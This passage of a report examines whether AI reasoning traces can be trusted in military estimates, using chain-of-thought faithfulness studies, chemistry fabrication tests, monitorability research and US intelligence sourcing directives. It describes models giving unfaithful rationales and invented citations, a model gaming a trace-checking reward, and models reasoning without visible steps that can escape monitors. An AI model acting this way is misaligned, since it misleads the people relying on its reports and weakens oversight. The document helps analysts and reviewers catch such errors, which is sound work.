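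Some of the contradictions may come from faulty recall, because the wording of a question could affect which facts the model retrieves. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts alone, such as two release dates for one film, at least one of which is a fabrication. In about 18% of the pairs, the model used the same facts both times and changed only its argument, which faulty recall cannot explain. The researchers also found signs of the yes-or-no leaning inside the models before the reasoning began, but they do not claim that it causes the answers.

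A staff comparing courses of action can use the same test, asking in one session whether the northern route is riskier than the southern, and in another whether the southern is riskier than the northern. If the model answers yes to both, neither argument is a good reason to choose a route, however sensible it looks.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for right answers with faulty traces, using 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* an equation has solutions. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" to rule out every *n* above 1. The answer was right, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate session, the same model judged the step invalid. The reasoning models took fewer of these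 shortcuts than their ordinary counterparts from the same three developers.

The equivalent in an enemy estimate would be a phrase such as "after a review of all reporting" when the trace discusses only one report. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a trace is more useful for discounting a bad answer than for certifying a good one, because a trace without visible flaws may still leave out what determined the answer.

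### False statements in chemistry traces

Checking every statement in a trace usually takes a lot of work. Chemistry is an exception, because a program can compare a statement about a molecule with the molecule's structure. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used such a program to test four reasoning models on twelve tasks, such as working out a molecule from a written description.

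They focused on functional groups, small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its characteristic behaviour. They counted a claimed group as a fabrication if it was not in the question, the model's answer, or the reference answer where there was one. In one case, a model called Chem-R mentioned nitrogen in its trace and then gave the correct molecule, which contains no nitrogen.

Chem-R gave exactly the right molecule for 41% of 3,300 descriptions. Nearly a third of those right answers (13% of all cases) came with a reasoning trace that contained at least one fabrication. Fabrications were about equally common in traces that led to wrong answers.

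In the trivia tests by Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, a false fact in the trace often went with a wrong answer. The results probably differ because a chemistry question supplies most of the necessary information, while a trivia answer has to come from memory, and related facts in the trace help the model retrieve it. A false statement in a trace is therefore probably a stronger sign of error in a recalled detail than in a conclusion drawn from a supplied file.

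Li and colleagues also measured fabrication at successive stages in the training of one line of models.

| Stage | Share of claims that are fabricated |
|---|---|
| Original model, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After fine-tuning on chemistry with written reasoning | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After reinforcement learning that also checks the claims in the trace | 4.3% |

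Reinforcement learning that scored only the answer did not change the fabrication rate, since the reward did not depend on what the trace contained. In the last stage, the model was rewarded for a right answer only if the trace had no fabricated claims. The fabrication rate fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, and task performance did not decline.

Part of this improvement may come from a shortcut. After the last stage, the model wrote its complete answer inside the trace in 22% of cases, up from 14%. Li and colleagues suspect that it chooses a molecule early and then describes it, so that its claims pass the check. The scoring allows this because a claim counts as supported if it matches the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. The result also comes from a single line of models. The program checks only statements about molecular structure, and no such program exists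 for statements about how a colonel makes decisions.

The researchers then tested whether the claims in the trace affected the answer. For 669 right answers, they replaced the name of a functional group with a wrong one, first in the trace and then in the question.

| Change | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrong group in the trace | 34 (5.1%) |
| Wrong group in the question | 276 (41.3%) |

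The model evidently relied far more on the question than on its own statements about it. But the rest of the trace did affect its answers. When the researchers replaced the whole trace with one from another problem, about 30% of right answers changed.

Much of that influence seems to come from rough drafts of the molecule, which Chem-R writes in a text notation called SMILES. Among answers whose traces contained such a draft, a wrong draft spoiled 11.4% and wrong group names spoiled 5.7%. In the model trained with checks on its claims, the figures were 31.9% and 1.8%. The drafts helped produce the answer, while the sentences easiest for a chemist to read had little effect on it.

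A trace for a leadership profile could have the same mixture. Suppose it contains a list of Dosek's postings and a remark about an invented staff-college thesis on river crossings, and the profile concludes that he is experienced in river operations. The list alone may have determined the conclusion, even though the thesis looks like the better evidence.

### Problems that need written steps

The chemistry drafts also support a more favourable view of traces. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so in a long calculation it must write down intermediate results to use later. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) calls this serial computation and notes that current reasoning models make extensive use of written steps for it. If a problem is too hard to solve without those steps, the trace must contain much of the computation, and a reader can learn a lot from it.

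When three battalions share two bridges in a movement plan, the model has to keep track of which battalion is on which bridge and when. If someone changed one crossing time in the reasoning trace, the later times would have to change too, so an officer who followed the times would be following the steps that produced the plan.

The hint tests do little to weaken this argument, because a model needs no working-out to choose the option that a professor prefers. A low acknowledgement rate on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence about traces of long calculations. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people who check traces will miss some misbehaviour, but they add that every other known method of oversight is imperfect too, and they recommend preserving readable traces. Arcuschin and colleagues stress that most of the traces they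 tested were faithful. Training may also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports a method that encourages models to keep more information about the final output in the trace, which made their behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the contents of a trace can still be false. If the model misremembers how much load a bridge can bear, it will faithfully use the wrong figure throughout the movement plan. A benefit from reasoning also doesn't prove that the particular words mattered, since Gekhman and colleagues raised a model's accuracy by filling its trace with "Let me think." Even when the model does its calculation in the trace, it can omit the reason it chose one assumption over another, such as a remark by the intelligence chief.

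The argument also applies more to some parts of a staff product than to others. The model needs written steps to produce the movement plan, but it either recalls Dosek's date of birth or guesses it. The trace is therefore likely to be least informative about isolated facts, which a reader also cannot check by logic.

Models are also becoming able to solve harder problems without written steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a trace to better base models and some changes in architecture. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in the institute's tests GPT-6 Astra solved,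 without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

The same student could work out the brigade's travel time to the river in well under a minute. A current model may be able to reach a conclusion that simple without its trace, and the steps it displays may not be the ones that produced the answer. Even a complicated estimate consists largely of short inferences like this one.

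### Full, summarised and hidden traces

How much an analyst can check also depends on how much of the trace the product displays. Besides OpenAI's summaries, *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how two other vendors handled traces, according to their May 2026 documentation. Anthropic's programming interface could return the full trace, a summary or neither, and by default it returned neither for the Fable and Mythos models. Google displayed the reasoning next to the answer in one of its developer consoles.

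The table sets the three kinds of display against the four properties.

| Property | Full trace | Summary | Hidden trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The reader can check every statement | The reader can check the statements that the summary includes | The reader can check only the answer |
| Validity | The reader can check each written step | Missing steps may hide a bad inference | The reader can check only an argument given in the answer |
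| Agreement with the answer | The reader can compare the two | The reader can compare only the summary with the answer | No check is possible |
| Faithfulness | Needs an experiment | Needs an experiment, and an omission may be the summary's | An experiment can test what moves the answer, but there is no trace to compare |

A summary is also generated text, and it can make a trace look better or worse than it is. Suppose the full trace contains the sentence "The file gives no date for the exercise, so assume last spring." A summary might reduce this to "The brigade exercised last spring," which presents an assumption as a fact. A summary may also drop the full trace's mention of the intelligence chief, which would make a faithful trace look unfaithful. Yu and colleagues accept that a summary can help people check an answer, especially if they have not seen the prompt.

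If the trace is hidden, Yu and colleagues would record its properties as unknown rather than record that nothing is wrong. They also note that showing or hiding the trace can affect the model's behaviour, including how often it abstains. A staff that tests a product with visible traces and then uses it with hidden ones should therefore test abstention again with the traces hidden.

The experiment with the intelligence chief's opinion still partly works when the trace is hidden. The analyst can see predictions of Wednesday rise from 4 in 20 to 15 in 20 and learn that the opinion influenced the estimate, but cannot check whether the model mentioned it. Comparing answers with and without the hint is useful even for experimental models whose intermediate steps are not text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses this comparison to identify the answers that depended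 on a hint, and then compares how well different methods detect that dependence.

An analyst can use a simple test on any product to see whether an opinion in the prompt changes the estimate. The analyst requests the estimate several times with no opinion in the prompt, several times with "The intelligence chief expects Wednesday" and several times with "The intelligence chief expects Friday". If the predicted day changes to match the chief's opinion, the estimate does not independently support that opinion, whatever reasons appear in the trace.

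## Invented conclusions with a documented-looking rationale in staff work

An officer who pastes a reasoning trace into an estimate puts it where readers expect to find the justification. The case for worrying about this has three premises:

1. Staffs and intelligence agencies treat a written rationale as a sign that someone has done the analysis.
2. A model can write such a rationale for a false conclusion.
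3. Readers cannot tell from its form whether a rationale belongs to a true conclusion or a false one.

If all three are true, a trace can raise readers' confidence in a fabrication. The argument also assumes that readers judge a rationale by its form. Readers who check the facts can avoid this problem, so it matters what the rules require reviewers to check.

### What the rules require

US intelligence agencies have detailed rules on rationales because of two failures. According to National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction led Congress to mandate reviews of the agencies' analytic methods. The standards for these reviews are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The office's Directive 206,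 *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, adds rules on citations.

The table sets some of the main requirements against what a pasted trace supplies.

| Requirement | Directive | What a trace supplies | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support each judgement with relevant information and coherent reasoning | 203 | The reasoning | The information, unless the model read it in a document |
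| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | 203 | Words such as "assume" and "therefore" | Any sign that a statement came from the model's memory |
| Explain the uncertainty of major judgements | 203 | Often a "probably" | An account of how good the sources are |
| Assess plausible alternatives | 203 | Sometimes an option that the model considered and dropped | Evidence for and against that option |
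| Cite a source wherever the analysis depends on one | 206 | Nothing, or a reference that may be invented | The originator, an identifier, the date and the page |

A reasoning trace can look much like what Directive 203 requires without citing any source. Directive 206 is harder to satisfy by appearance alone because it requires numbered endnotes that let a reader find each source, preferably the most original one available. An analyst following it should therefore look for the biography or report behind a model's statement rather than cite the model. If the model recalled the statement from training, it usually cannot identify that document.

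In US Army planning doctrine, a staff estimate sets out the situation and assumptions, analyses and compares the courses of action, and ends with a recommendation. Planners should replace assumptions with facts whenever they can. A model can fill in every heading, but staff can't treat a figure it recalls and lists under "facts" as a fact until someone has confirmed it.

Directive 203 makes its standards the core criteria for each agency's regular product reviews, and those reviewers look for a written rationale. But the directive also requires the rationale to rest on information, and it has a separate standard for accuracy. A reviewer who only checks that a product has the required elements treats a rationale as a sign of analysis, while one who applies both directives in full does not. The directives don't show which kind of reviewer is more common.

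Directives 203 and 206 also leave a lot of staff work uncovered. Directive 203 binds intelligence organisations, not an operations staff comparing courses of action. Directive 206 covers only designated types of product, and in a crisis or a unit-level operation an agency may issue a product without full sourcing if it adds the sources and reissues it within 30 days. A commander may well have acted on the estimate by then. Some officers think such standards do not suit the pace of operations at lower levels, a view that War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* calls a misconception.

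### Citing a model correctly

A newer standard, ICS 206-01, which ODNI issued in December 2024, sets out how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems, Federal News Network reported. According to Pangea Research, a site on open-source intelligence, the standard treats an AI tool as a source. The citation should give enough detail, such as the model version, prompt and settings, for a reader to judge what the tool contributed.

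Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies must also keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as feasible. Their personnel remain accountable for the analysis and must be able to challenge and reject a model's recommendations.

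The directive exempts AI that a department provides to its own intelligence organisations, if the system runs outside intelligence networks and nobody uses it for intelligence purposes. This gap matters for planning staffs because a logistics plan written on GenAI.mil would probably fall outside the directive.

Under these rules, a reader learns that a model was involved, which is useful but does not make the model's statements true. An endnote could correctly name the model, version and prompt behind the sentence about Colonel Dosek's staff-college thesis, even though the thesis does not exist. The same problem existed before AI. Directive 206 already requires agencies to keep a record of sources such as chat transcripts for at least a year, but that record shows only what someone wrote in the chat.

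### When any conclusion can have a rationale

There is little doubt that a model can write a rationale for a false conclusion. At the Army War College, ChatGPT supported an answer with an invented reference to the curriculum. Models have also argued for the same answer to two opposite questions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 write a case for answers that DeepSeek-R1 had given to exam problems, including wrong ones. In another part of the study, the explanations included arguments both for and against the same answer.

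How much a rationale should reassure a reader depends on how often false conclusions come with one. Suppose 70% of a staff's conclusions are right. Officers write a coherent rationale for 90% of the right conclusions but for only 30% of the wrong ones, because it is hard to build a good case on bad analysis. The chance that a conclusion with a coherent rationale is right is then:

(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.63/0.72 ≈ 88%

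Now suppose a model writes the rationales, and produces a coherent one for 98% of right conclusions and 95% of wrong ones:

(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.686/0.971 ≈ 71%

A reader now learns almost nothing from the rationale, since it raises the justified confidence in a conclusion only from 70% to 71%. A commander who still relies on the old rule of thumb will be 88% confident. These numbers are invented, but the result depends only on the model being nearly as good at defending wrong answers as right ones.

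Automated reviews could make this worse. CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help the agency's analysts draft key judgements and check drafts against tradecraft standards (GovExec, 2026). Humans would stay involved, although the agency had already produced a report without them, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). If a check looks only for a rationale, an alternative and a statement of confidence, a model can pass it by writing all three.

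### Experiments on readers

Palod and colleagues tested whether readers can tell good rationales from bad. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates online. Each person saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem themselves. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

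| What the group saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| A case for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| A case for and a case against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The share of wrong answers accepted follows from the other two columns, because half of the answers were wrong.

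Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures only partly support this. People who saw a trace accepted more answers, but nearly all of the increase was in right answers, which rose by 15 points, while wrong answers rose by 2. Pure persuasion would have raised both by about the same amount. Of the answers readers accepted, 47% were wrong when they saw no explanation and 42% when they saw a trace. Palod and colleagues nevertheless write that traces increase false trust compared with showing the answer alone.

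The results are too uncertain to rule out that a trace made readers noticeably worse, or noticeably better, at rejecting wrong answers. Each group judged at most 100 wrong answers, so the 2-point rise has a margin of error of about 14 points even if every judgement was independent. The written case for the answer looks more worrying, with a 5-point rise for wrong answers, but that is also within the margin of error.

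The problems also differ from most staff questions. A long physics derivation has many steps that can look doubtful to someone who learned some physics at school, whereas a statement about a colonel's career has none.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 308 people who answered difficult objective questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. They also made people more confident in their final answer and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which is close to the effect the argument predicts.

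Sources increased people's reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced their reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, which the researchers had not planted, so something else about those three questions may have made people cautious.

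The two experiments had different results for wrong answers, but they tested different things. Theta's explanations were short supporting details, more like a written argument for an answer than a full trace. A trace often includes doubts and abandoned attempts, which may warn a reader. If so, an officer who tidies a trace before pasting it into an estimate could remove those warnings.

Other work suggests that readers are poor judges of a rationale on its own. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and others in which people who saw answers one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones. A rationale's form may still carry some information. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people rated four kinds of trace, 25 people per kind, and found verifiably correct traces the easiest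 to follow. An algorithm had generated those traces, so their tidy format may explain the ratings.

None of these experiments used military analysts. Professional analysts know more about their subject and have training in checking sources, which should help them, but they work under time pressure and inside a hierarchy. The nearest military observation is a single remark by the wargame player who defended Donovan's flawed plan.

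### The weight of a tank

A made-up estimate shows how an error can pass a careful reading. A staff asks a reasoning model where Colonel Dosek's brigade will attack. The file contains an engineer report on the two bridges over the river between the armies, but nothing on the brigade's tanks. The model confuses the brigade with a neighbouring one that has received a new, heavier tank. An officer pastes the trace into the estimate under "Justification":

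1. The northern bridge can bear 50 tonnes and the southern bridge 70 tonnes.
2. The brigade's tanks weigh 62 tonnes.
3. The tanks are therefore too heavy for the northern bridge but can use the southern one.
4. Assume that the brigade will use the existing bridges and will not attack without its tanks.
5. The main attack will therefore very likely come along the southern road.

In fact Dosek's tanks weigh 44 tonnes and can use either bridge.

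| Sentence | Where it came from | What it needs | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read in the file | A source | The engineer report confirms it |
| 2 | Recalled | A source | No support in the file; an equipment list shows 44 tonnes |
| 3 | Inferred from 1 and 2 | A logic check | The step is valid, but the result is false |
| 4 | Assumed | Evidence, and a note of what changes if it is wrong | Unknown |
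| 5 | Inferred from 3 and 4 | A logic check | The step is reasonable, but its support has gone |

A reviewer who reads only for coherence will find nothing wrong. The comparisons are correct, each conclusion follows from what comes before it, and the estimate labels an assumption. That label may do harm, because the reviewer can take it to mean that everything unlabeled is established. The reviewer then pays more attention to sentence 4, where a bridging unit or an infantry-only attack would change the result, than to sentence 2.

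Checking for coherence cannot test the weight, because the argument would be the same for any figure above 50 and up to 70 tonnes. In Yu and colleagues' terms, sentence 2 is an unsupported premise, and sentences 3 and 5 reuse it. The trace contains no invalid inference, and the answer agrees with it.

The error also changes how confident the estimate sounds. Suppose a southern attack is 85% likely if the tanks weigh 62 tonnes, and 40% likely if they weigh 44, since the northern road is shorter. Directive 203 has a fixed scale of terms, on which 85% is "very likely". Suppose also that a weight the model recalls has a 25% chance of being wrong in this way. Before anyone checks it, the chance of a southern attack is:

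0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.40 ≈ 74%

That is only "likely" on the same scale. The figure falls to 40%, or "unlikely", once someone looks up the tank. A commander who moved the reserve south because of the "very likely" rating would have acted on a number nobody had looked up.

Later documents can cite a real source for the false weight. If the logistics section writes that the tanks weigh 62 tonnes "according to the intelligence estimate", its endnote refers to a genuine document with a date and a page number. A reader has to check the estimate itself to discover that the figure is based only on a model's reasoning trace. This is a good reason for Directive 206's preference for the most original source.

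Applied in full, the directives would probably have caught the mistake. Under Directive 203, analysts should consider what happens to a judgement if a key assumption is wrong. Doing this for the weight would have shown that the whole estimate depends on it. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what an AI tool would have to do for an analyst to meet two of the nine standards. It would cite source documents, mark exact quotations and separate facts from descriptions of them. For example, if a surveillance team saw a driver run several lights, writing that the driver "drove evasively" would be an interpretation. Such a tool would show a citation beside sentence 1 and a blank beside sentence 2, and a blank is much easier to notice than a wrong number.

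### Readers who check the trace

The tank example also supports a reply to the argument. Without the trace, the estimate would have contained only sentence 5, and a reviewer would not have known that it depended on the weight of a tank. The trace showed the false premise, and a quick check of an equipment list exposed the error.

This reply is right about readers who check. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw traces scored higher, which is weak evidence for this. Palod and colleagues also report that traces and summaries seemed most useful to people who were familiar with a problem, while people who doubted they could solve it did better with arguments for and against. A tank specialist on the staff would benefit more from the trace than a general reader would.

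But a reader needs a source to check a premise against. Handbooks list tank weights, though they may not list which tank a particular brigade has. If the premise concerns Dosek's conduct under pressure or a thesis in a foreign archive, the reader may see it in the trace but have no way to test it.

Length is another limit. The example has five sentences, but a trace of 4,000 tokens has very roughly 200. At a minute per sentence, checking one estimate would take more than three hours. A reviewer can save time by starting from the conclusion and checking only the statements it depends on.

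Since a trace may not be faithful, the reviewer should also rerun the request with the weight corrected to 44 tonnes. If the model predicts a southern attack just as often, the prediction was probably based on something other than the weight.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment closer to this kind of work. Participants judge whether an answer is right and, if they think it is wrong, give feedback at the step where they found the error. The researchers measure how many answers people judge correctly and how many wrong answers the feedback repairs. In a military version, researchers could plant a false weight in some traces and give officers the file and an equipment list.

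A staff could also ask for a case against the predicted axis, in line with Directive 203's requirement to assess alternatives. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, this was the only condition in which people accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers than when they saw the answer alone, though the 6-point difference is within the margin of error. It would not reliably help with the tank, because a model that puts the weight at 62 tonnes may use that figure in both cases, making the case against a southern attack unfairly weak.

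Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before consulting a model. An officer who had already compared the two roads would have had reason to ask why the model ruled one of them out.

### Analysts who rationalise

Human analysts also write persuasive cases for false conclusions, as in the faulty 2002 estimate on Iraq. Directive 203 exists largely because readers could not rely on confident, well-argued products from experienced analysts. The directive has not solved the problem. National Intelligence University describes its guidance on confidence as hard to apply because the directive did not define the levels and because agencies used the terms inconsistently.

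This is a good argument against banning models while leaving the review process as it is. A reviewer who accepts an unsourced tank weight from a captain has the same problem as one who accepts it from a model. How much worse the model makes things depends on how often people write a coherent rationale for a wrong conclusion. The experiments on readers do not measure this share, so the calculation above uses an invented figure of 30%. If the share is 90% instead, the chance that a human conclusion with a coherent rationale is right falls from 88% to 70%, and the model is no worse.

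The comparison still leaves out the time it takes to write a case. An analyst needs hours to build a detailed case for the wrong axis of attack, and may notice the mistake while looking for evidence. A model can write ten such cases in a few minutes. Even if each one is no more misleading than a human's, a staff could receive far more of them than its reviewers can check. Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, makes the related argument in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms which reward speed and legibility can make deeper understanding harder to sustain.

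When asked where "62 tonnes" came from, a captain who wrote it can usually name the report or admit to having assumed the figure. A model generates a new answer, which may include an invented report. Under Directive 505, a person remains accountable for the analysis, but an officer who pasted in the model's reasoning trace without checking it can tell the commander only that the model wrote it.
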